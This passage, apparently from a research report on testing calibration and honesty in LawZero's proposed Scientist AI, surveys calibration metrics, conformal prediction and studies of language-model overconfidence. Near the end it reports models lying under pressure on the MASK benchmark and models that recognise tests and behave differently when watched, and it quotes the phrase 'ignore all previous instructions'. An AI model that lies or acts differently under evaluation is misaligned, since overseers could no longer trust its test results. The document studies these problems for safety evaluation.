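The test questions may also differ from those in deployment. Suppose a predictor is wrong about every drug interaction, and one in a thousand confident answers in the test concerns drug interactions. It has a 74% chance of passing, because the test will probably include no drug interactions. In a hospital pharmacy, nearly all its confident answers might be wrong. The tester can't infer the error rate in deployment from a clean test without assuming something about how the test and deployment questions differ. If no kind of confident answer is more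 than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the error rate can be at most ten times as high, so certifying a rate below 1% takes 2,995 clean answers instead of 299. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries.

The hardest problem is that many questions have no answer to check against. If 80% of a predictor's confident answers concern latent statements, its overall error rate could be up to about 80% even after a clean test on the other 20%. Checkable questions are also likely to be easier, since somebody has already settled them, and their answers may be in the training data. Mistakes in the answer key, on the other hand, can make a good predictor fail. If the key is wrong for 1% of questions, even a perfect predictor has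 only a 5% chance of a clean result on 299 questions.

### Expected calibration error

Counting errors tests whether confident answers are reliable, but it makes no use of the other probabilities a predictor gives. The usual summary of all of them is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the share of true statements in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For 1,000 answers in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

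| Stated probability | Answers | Average stated | Share true | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 300 | 10% | 14% | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| 33–67% | 300 | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 67–100% | 400 | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 0 points |

The ECE is 2.7 points, and the top bin shows no gap. Suppose that bin contains 200 answers at 91%, of which 99% are true, and 200 answers at 99%, of which 91% are true. The predictor is wrong nine times as often as it should be on its 99% answers, but its underconfidence at 91% cancels this error in the bin's average. Splitting the bin at 95% reveals two gaps of 8 points and raises the ECE to 5.9 points. Merging answers into bins can only hide miscalibration, which is why *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calls binned calibration weaker than calibration at every stated probability.

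Bins with very few answers create false gaps. If a perfectly calibrated predictor gives ten answers 90% confidence, the share that are true will differ from 90% by about 7 points on average, by chance. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average gap is 0.8 points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds in simulations that the number of bins that minimises bias in the estimated calibration error grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives limits on this bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of answers, and uses them to calculate the best number of bins.

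Better estimators subtract an estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) does. The correction is simplest for squared gaps. If a share s of the n answers in a bin is true, chance adds about s(1 − s)/(n − 1) to the squared gap. Suppose the predictor gives each statement a 90% probability and 80% of them are true, so the squared gap is 0.01. With ten answers, the correction is 0.018, so the result is below zero and gives no evidence of miscalibration. With 1,000 answers, the correction is only 0.00016, and nearly the whole gap remains.

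*V-ECE* (2026) splits the data in two so that gaps are not measured on the same data that revealed them. The tester uses the first part only to learn where the predictor is overconfident and where it is underconfident, then measures on the second part how far outcomes differ from the stated probabilities in the expected direction. In the example above, the first part should show that answers at 99% are too high and answers at 91% are too low, and the second part then gives a gap of 8 points for each. If a direction learned from the first part is wrong, the estimate comes out too low. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the estimate averages zero whichever directions the tester learned.

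Even a perfect estimate of ECE is a poor test of very confident answers. If statements given 99.9% confidence are true only 99% of the time, the predictor makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 points. If such answers make up a tenth of the total, they add 0.09 points to the ECE.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor, however bad, into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate it with a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

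1. Fit a model on one part of the patient records.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of the remaining patients, say 99 of them, and record the size of each error.
3. For 95% coverage, find the 95th smallest of these errors. Suppose it is 6 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, give the range from 6 below the model's prediction to 6 above it. If the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the range is 6 to 18.

If the new patient is of the same kind as the 99 held-out patients, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest, and so of falling within the range. This guarantee holds for a finite sample and doesn't depend on the model being right, since a bad model only makes the ranges wider. The method needs at least 19 held-out patients to guarantee 95% coverage and at least 999 to guarantee 99.9%.

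The patients need to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If the new patient comes from another hospital, or the disease has changed since the doctors collected the records, the new error may tend to be larger than the old ones, and the guarantee fails.

The method also works for true-or-false statements. The tester gives each of 999 held-out statements a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the predictor assigned to the correct answer, and finds the 990th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7. For a new statement, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the predictor assigns 95% to "true", only "true" remains. If it assigns 60%, both answers remain, which amounts to "unknown".

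The correct answer is now in the set at least 99% of the time, but the definite answers can be much less reliable. A set with both answers is never wrong, so if 90% of the sets contain both, all the errors fall on the other 10%, and up to one in ten definite answers can be false. Epistemic caution has the same weakness because it also bounds failures as a share of all questions.

Coverage is also an average over cases. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Coverage of 95% for every individual patient would be better, but they cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution.

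Suppose patients differ in some continuous measurement, such as an exact blood reading. The records will almost certainly contain nobody within some tiny distance of a new patient's reading, so they would look the same if patients that close to the reading reacted completely differently to the drug. A method that guarantees coverage for every patient under every distribution has to allow for any such reaction, so its ranges must be infinitely long on average.

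Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges wide enough to miss only 0.5% of patients overall meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one group of 10%, that group still has 95% coverage. Their main result is that, when patients differ continuously, no method can meet the requirement with ranges that are much shorter on average than those from this crude approach.

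Useful guarantees are possible if the doctor names a limited set of groups in advance, as in multicalibration. A modified method calculates a range for each group and gives a patient in several groups the widest of their ranges. A richer set of groups requires more data. Guarantees are also possible under assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate coverage if the errors follow a mixture of distributions.

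An average guarantee for a predictor's answers has the same limits. Without further assumptions, neither a clean test on a random sample of questions nor a small failure mass can guarantee that any particular answer is reliable. A guarantee for a particular subject requires naming that subject and either testing it separately or justifying an assumption that results from other subjects carry over to it.

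### Selective prediction

A system that may abstain can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Selective prediction studies this trade-off. The tester ranks the answers by confidence and records how the error rate changes as the required confidence rises. For example, a predictor that classifies 1,000 statements as true or false might produce this record:

| Confidence required | Share answered | Errors | Error rate among answers |
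|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 120 | 12% |
| 80% | 60% | 30 | 5% |
| 95% | 30% | 6 | 2% |
| 99% | 10% | 1 | 1% |

The table shows how many questions a predictor must leave unanswered to guarantee that its confident errors are rare, so it reveals when a predictor is safe only because it hardly ever answers. It doesn't show whether the stated probabilities are right. If the predictor gave 70% wherever it now gives 99%, and lowered its other probabilities without changing their order, it could produce the same ranking and the same error rate at each share of questions answered.

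Raising the threshold also leaves fewer answers to test. The bottom row contains 100 answers with one error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 4.7%. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results makes the estimate too optimistic. To avoid this, the tester can choose the threshold on one half of the data and test it on the other, or correct for the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, the chance of a false pass at each one must be at most 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the required number of clean answers from 299 to 528.

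### Separating ignorance from chance

Johnson and colleagues train a predictor on pairs of answers to distinguish uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. They call a calibrated predictor second-order calibrated if it also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it cannot tell apart. They prove that a predictor has this property if it is calibrated when predicting pairs of independent answers to the same question.

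The reported variance is

V = p × (p′ − p),

where p is the probability of an answer and p′ is its probability after the predictor has seen the same answer once. In the earlier example, where the chance of heads is either 80% or 20%, one toss of heads raises the forecast from 50% to 68%. This gives V = 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, which is right, because both possible chances are 30 points from 50% and 0.3² = 0.09. For a known fair coin, V is zero. A small V also limits the error. If V is 0.0001, the true chance is within 4.5 points of the forecast in at least 95% of such cases.

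The ratio p/p′ helps when an answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone asks for a digit of π, and experts state the digit half the time and otherwise say only whether it is odd or even. A predictor that can determine that the digit is 7 gives the reply "It is 7" a probability of 50% before and after seeing an expert give that reply, so the ratio is 1. A predictor that can't determine the digit gives the reply a probability of 5% before and 50% after, so the ratio is 0.1. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a predictor is calibrated on pairs, the chance that its answer is one an expert would never give is, on average, at most 1 minus this ratio. This bound is 0% in the first case and 90% in the second.

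The method was tested on a small transformer trained on questions about the digits of π, with 120 answers sampled for each of the first 3,000 digits. The rate of false answers was usually slightly below the bound. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated predictor, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly for malformed answers. When the system answered selectively, filtering by this ratio allowed more answers at a lower error rate than the other methods tested.

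Johnson and colleagues also show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor doesn't need to be calibrated beforehand. With enough held-out pairs of outcomes for the same question, a tester can adjust the predictor's variance estimates to get error limits for the true chances. These limits are valid on average over questions, without assumptions about the distribution. One outcome per question isn't enough to do this. Most latent statements have only one outcome or none, and asking two experts instead would measure how well the predictor knows what experts say.

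### Testing caution without the posterior

All these methods compare answers with outcomes. None of them tests epistemic caution directly, because nobody can compute the posterior P_n for open questions.

Counting false answers is an imperfect substitute for counting failures of caution. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 99.5% to 200 statements to which a calibrated posterior assigns 70%. All 200 answers are failures of caution, but about 140 of the statements are true, so counting false answers catches only about 60 of the failures. The count will also include false answers that aren't failures of caution if the posterior also assigns high probability to false statements.

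For open questions, testers therefore have to rely on proxies, some of them suggested by Bengio and colleagues and others available from the methods above:

| Proxy | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problems with a known posterior | Every failure, counted directly | Failures that arise only with a broad prior and real records |
| Statements that a long calculation can settle | Confident answers that the calculation contradicts | Errors in weighing uncertain evidence |
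| Questions whose answers become known later | Confident false answers | Unwarranted answers that happen to be true, and questions that never get an answer |
| Paraphrases, translations and contradictions | Answers that cannot all match the posterior | Mistakes that the predictor makes consistently |
| The same question with more computation | Confidence that disappears with more draws or training | Errors that more computation hasn't yet corrected |
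| Several independently trained predictors | Confidence that depends on the training run | Errors that all the predictors share |

The last proxy can badly underestimate error. Johnson and colleagues trained eight networks to predict how people would label ambiguous images, and used the disagreement among the networks to estimate their error. On a harder version of the task, the estimated squared error was 0.014 but the actual squared error was 0.148, because the networks' predictions were much closer to one another than to the people's labels.

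Statements that a calculation can settle are the most useful proxy for a sample-size test. The exact posterior of such a statement is 0 or 1, so a confident answer is a failure of caution exactly when it is false. A tester could ask a predictor for the results of programs that nobody has run, collect 299 confident answers and then run the programs. If every answer is correct, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the predictor's confident answers to such questions are failures. The result wouldn't carry over to questions about a person's motives or a drug's long-term effects, where the predictor has to weigh conflicting reports and no program can supply the answer.

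## What tests of language models show about confidence and honesty

Nobody outside LawZero can yet run these tests on a Scientist AI, but researchers have run many of them on language models. A language model's confidence in an answer can mean the probability it assigns to the words, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or the number it states when asked how sure it is. A model can be well calibrated in one sense and badly calibrated in another.

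### Why predicting text favours calibration

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The usual penalty is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so miscalibration raises the average penalty. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to one of two possible answers, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 1.004 bits, and moving to 60% would lower it to 0.971 bits. We would expect a model to learn such a simple correction over long training.

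In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for whole responses. They consider what happens to the loss if every response whose probability is above some threshold has that probability multiplied by the same factor. The rate at which the loss changes equals the model's calibration gap at that threshold, so a model with a gap has not reached a minimum of the loss. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

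Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because a model can word one answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped them by meaning. If 40 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 80%. They ran over 650 experiments on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, using models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The small models were about as well calibrated as the large ones, although they answered fewer questions correctly.

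They propose that a model can correct its confidence in "Paris" only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give that answer. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment in a certain family would improve it. They assume that training makes all the improvements these adjustments allow, and support this with partial proofs and an experiment. In the experiment, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

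Reasoning step by step can break this pattern, because the model can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. On school maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality. This matters for Scientist AI because its Explainer also puts reasoning between question and answer. Even if a network's immediate answers are well calibrated, averages over its reasoning may not be.

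### How later training damages it

After the first stage, developers train the model to be a useful assistant, often by reinforcement learning. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If the model gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right, its average reward is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model to always give the first answer, and measuring its confidence by repeated sampling will then show 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

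Nakkiran and colleagues found that many assistant models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Their most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example dialogues were fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained to favour the answers people prefer, was much worse. Only the first two stages of training use a proper scoring rule. The comparison rules out differences in size or original training data, but a single family of models can't establish that the scoring rule is the cause.

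### Kalai and colleagues on hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time. They argue that the first stage of training makes such errors likely and that common ways of grading models preserve them.

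The first part of the argument links generating sentences to classifying them. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. We test this classifier on a mixture that is half valid responses from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. The theorem, for a training distribution that contains no errors, is that

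error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the calibration gap at the threshold.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid responses. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates those errors at least as often as their share of E. Each valid response it rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the model generates those responses with a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model has to generate rejected responses as often as they occur in the training distribution. If many valid responses are rejected, errors must make up the difference.

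For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the model is calibrated, at least 39% of the model's responses are false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is an estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

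The theorem implies that a base model which never errs on such questions must be miscalibrated. It applies to systems that have to produce a response from the distribution they learned, so it does not undermine a calibration guarantee for a predictor that only assigns probabilities to statements. Such a predictor can assign 0.3% to "Kalai was born on 30 September", and the same to every other date, without asserting anything false. Kalai and colleagues also note that a system with a database of answers could avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" to everything else.

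If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never scores lower than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, while the tenth gives at most partial credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. If the model is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.5 points, so it should answer.

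The evidence for this second part is less direct than the proof of the first. Most benchmarks reward guessing, but this doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause, since developers also train models on human preferences and can reward abstention even if leaderboards don't. The proposal may also be hard to adopt. Even if every benchmark changed its rules, a company whose model often abstains could lose users to a rival whose model guesses. A model also needs good estimates of its chance of being right to follow the stated threshold, and changing the grading scheme can encourage such estimates but can't provide them.

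### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Changing the reward during training is a more direct test of the idea. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded it with

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was correct, and −q² if it was wrong.

If the answer has a chance p of being correct, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance.

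Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic penalty (in natural logarithms), an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then measured its accuracy and expected calibration error on new questions of this kind and on six other sets:

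| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| The same, plus a separate model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 24 points |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

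The calibration reward nearly eliminated the error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones it reduced the base model's error from 53 points to 21, which is still far too large for anyone who needs to rely on a 99% answer. The choice of measure also matters a great deal, because base models are well calibrated when researchers count repeated answers, but this one was badly calibrated in the numbers it stated.

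*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a weakness in the earlier method, which is that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to try. The usual algorithm compares several responses to the same question. If they all state 95%, the comparison can favour the correct ones, but it can't show that stating 60% would have earned a higher reward. Like some other work, *RL-ARC* (2026) changes what the model has to state, asking for confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

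*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for answering as many questions as possible within a set tolerance for error. Removing the squared-error term from its reward made little difference or even helped. This is encouraging for systems that are allowed to abstain, but a model can earn a reward that depends only on how it ranks its answers by confidence even if the answers it gives with 99% confidence are not correct 99% of the time.

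### Frontier models on easier and harder questions

Recent models can look well or badly calibrated depending on the test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives results for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with expected calibration errors as low as 7 points, although a human tester did better than any of them. Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder collection of 2,500 academic questions, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026. Two models appear in both sets of results:

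| Model | Accuracy, ConfidenceBench | Calibration error, ConfidenceBench | Accuracy, Humanity's Last Exam | Calibration error, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7 points | 34% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 9 points | 46% | 50 points |

The two error columns are not strictly comparable because Scale AI takes the root of the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large gaps, but that can't explain such a large difference. The models mostly failed to lower their confidence when the questions became harder.

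Two features of Humanity's Last Exam may make models look more overconfident than they are. The encyclopedia article reports an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the exam's answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one counts as overconfident. Selecting questions because models find them hard has a similar effect. Suppose a calibrated predictor gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, of which 100 are false. If a tester discards 800 of the questions it got right as too easy, half the remaining answers are false, even though the predictor has not changed.

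Accuracy on this exam has since risen. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Higher accuracy reduces the room for overconfidence, but it doesn't measure whether a model signals uncertainty about the answers it still gets wrong.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested language models on questions they had to answer from evidence, and found that their stated confidence often didn't match their accuracy. When the evidence was not buried among other material, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its average stated confidence on these answers was 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but it made 21. Burying the evidence hardly changed its confidence or accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried and mildly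 overconfident when it was, so the degree of overconfidence varies between current models.

The most extreme result comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and excluded 13 after an audit. On the other 87, the model gave itself a 62% chance of success on average but resolved only 10%. The average squared error of its forecasts was 0.351, whereas stating 50% every time would have given 0.25. Its expected calibration error was 51 points, as large as the overall gap between confidence and success, so the model must have been overconfident at every level of confidence, to within rounding. These forecasts were about the model's own abilities, so they don't measure how well it judges whether a conjecture is true.

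### Forecasting experiments

Questions about the outcomes of new experiments are closer to what Scientist AI is meant to answer. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 such questions from studies in physics, biology and chemistry that appeared after 31 March 2025. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a description of each experiment and asked them to predict the result without web access. They also asked each model to rate, from 1 to 5, its confidence and how predictable the result was without running the experiment.

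The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. These scores are low, since 40% of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options. If each of those had one correct option, guessing at random on them and getting every other question wrong would give an average score of 10% to 13%.

The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they stated high confidence, and they did no better on questions they called predictable than on those they called unpredictable. The experts' accuracy, by contrast, rose from about 5% on questions they called unpredictable to about 80% on those they called predictable. The experts were right about 20% of the time overall, so they can have called at most about a quarter of the questions predictable.

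The models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts called predictable, but they were no more confident on them. Background material that experts had selected raised accuracy by about 3 points on average and left confidence roughly the same. The models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, not as a probability, so the study can't show how far they were from calibration. It does show that their stated confidence was nearly useless for deciding which predictions to trust.

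### Honesty apart from accuracy

All these tests compare answers with facts, so they can't distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that says something it doesn't believe. Richard Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to separate the two. They ask a model a neutral question about a fact to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. The model counts as dishonest if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, whether or not that answer was true.

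Suppose a model has to say whether a drug passed its trial, first in reply to a neutral question and then as the manufacturer's press officer:

| Neutral answer | Answer as press officer | What happened | Belief accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Yes | Yes |
| Failed | Passed | Failed | Yes | No |
| Passed | Passed | Failed | No | Yes |
| Failed | Passed | Passed | No | No |

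In the last row, the model lies by saying something it believes is false, even though the statement happens to be true. Ren and colleagues reported that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure.

The method works only if the neutral answer is sincere. A model that gives the same false answer in both situations passes, as would the models that researchers in the earlier experiments trained to deny a secret consistently. People could also dispute whether a model playing a press officer asserts anything or only writes the lines the role requires, but the difference matters little to someone who reads those lines as information.

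A similar test would suit Scientist AI. LawZero expects that adding "I believe" to a question would not alone sway the system, and that the system would treat an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that someone wrote those words. Testers could put the same factual query in contexts that differ only in who wants which answer, and check whether the probability changes. Some change may be legitimate, because a manufacturer's interest in a result can be evidence about the reliability of its reports. Testers would therefore need contexts that carry no information about the fact itself.

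### Models that recognise tests

Any of these results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues cite work from 2025 on models that detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and a 2026 paper on whether models can also detect training. In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that a model that seems honest may be pretending, and that it will be very difficult to know whether it is.

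A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of honesty if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model gives strategic false answers to 2% of questions when it thinks it is in real use, and none when it recognises a test. If it never recognised tests, its chance of giving 299 correct answers in a row would be about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of test questions, only 0.2% of its test answers are false, and that chance rises to about 55%. A tester who knew that the model recognised at most 90% could compensate by checking ten times as many answers, but no number of answers would be enough if the model might recognise every test question.

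The effect on the calibration results is probably smaller, because there is no obvious reason for a model to withhold correct answers in a quiz, and it may even work in the other direction. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in "test-taking" mode, because they have been shaped by exams that reward guessing. Such a model may answer more cautiously when it is told the penalty for a wrong answer, so a calibration test should state its scoring rule.

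Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove the motive for behaving differently in tests, but the predictor would still be able to do so. A predictor that knows a lot about the world could easily recognise a well-known benchmark. Testers can reduce the problem by taking questions from actual use, or by asking for new calculations and forecasts whose answers nobody knows yet.

### What exists of Scientist AI

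As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published any measurements of a trained Predictor. In its account of the design, LawZero acknowledges that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. In April, Bengio told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering, more researchers and more computing power. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but training a model at the scale of the leading companies would cost billions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems.

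No result on language models measures epistemic caution, because none compares a model's answers with the posterior P_n. We can still use outcomes to put a lower limit on the number of failures if we assume that the posterior is calibrated on the questions asked. Suppose a model gives 123 answers with more than 99% confidence and 21 are false, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's record. If k of those answers had a posterior probability of at least 98%, we would expect at most 2% of the k to be false. Then k could be no more than about 104, even if all the other answers were false. At least 19 of the 123 answers would therefore have a posterior probability below 98%, which makes them failures at ρ = 0.02. But GPT-5.6 Sol's developers did not train it to match such a posterior, so its record is not evidence against the claim that the right kind of training would produce caution.

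The calibration of base models is the best support for the guarantee's premises. It shows that training on a proper scoring rule can produce calibrated answers, even in small networks, to questions the model wasn't trained to be calibrated on. This makes it more plausible that a network would approach a posterior if its objective rewarded that. The support is limited because calibration is a much weaker property than agreement with P_n on each question, and the evidence concerns averages over familiar kinds of question. The evidence also doesn't cover latent statements. Base models learn from text, and their calibration on trivia depends on that text usually being right.

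The damage from reinforcement learning was found in systems with a different training objective from LawZero's. It supports LawZero's diagnosis that rewarding answers for pleasing people or passing tests distorts them, but it does not show that LawZero's remedy works. Damani and colleagues show that a different reward can repair much of the damage, and that a network can learn to state its confidence as a number. However, their reward needs known correct answers, which exist for trivia and mathematics but not for a latent statement, and it helped considerably less on unfamiliar questions.

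SciPredict tested assistants too, so its results don't show how well Scientist AI would do, but the same questions would be a demanding test of it. The experts' judgements show that the descriptions contained enough information to tell many predictable experiments from unpredictable ones. A Predictor whose probabilities are close to a good posterior should therefore be confident about some of the 405 results, unsure about most, and right when it is confident.
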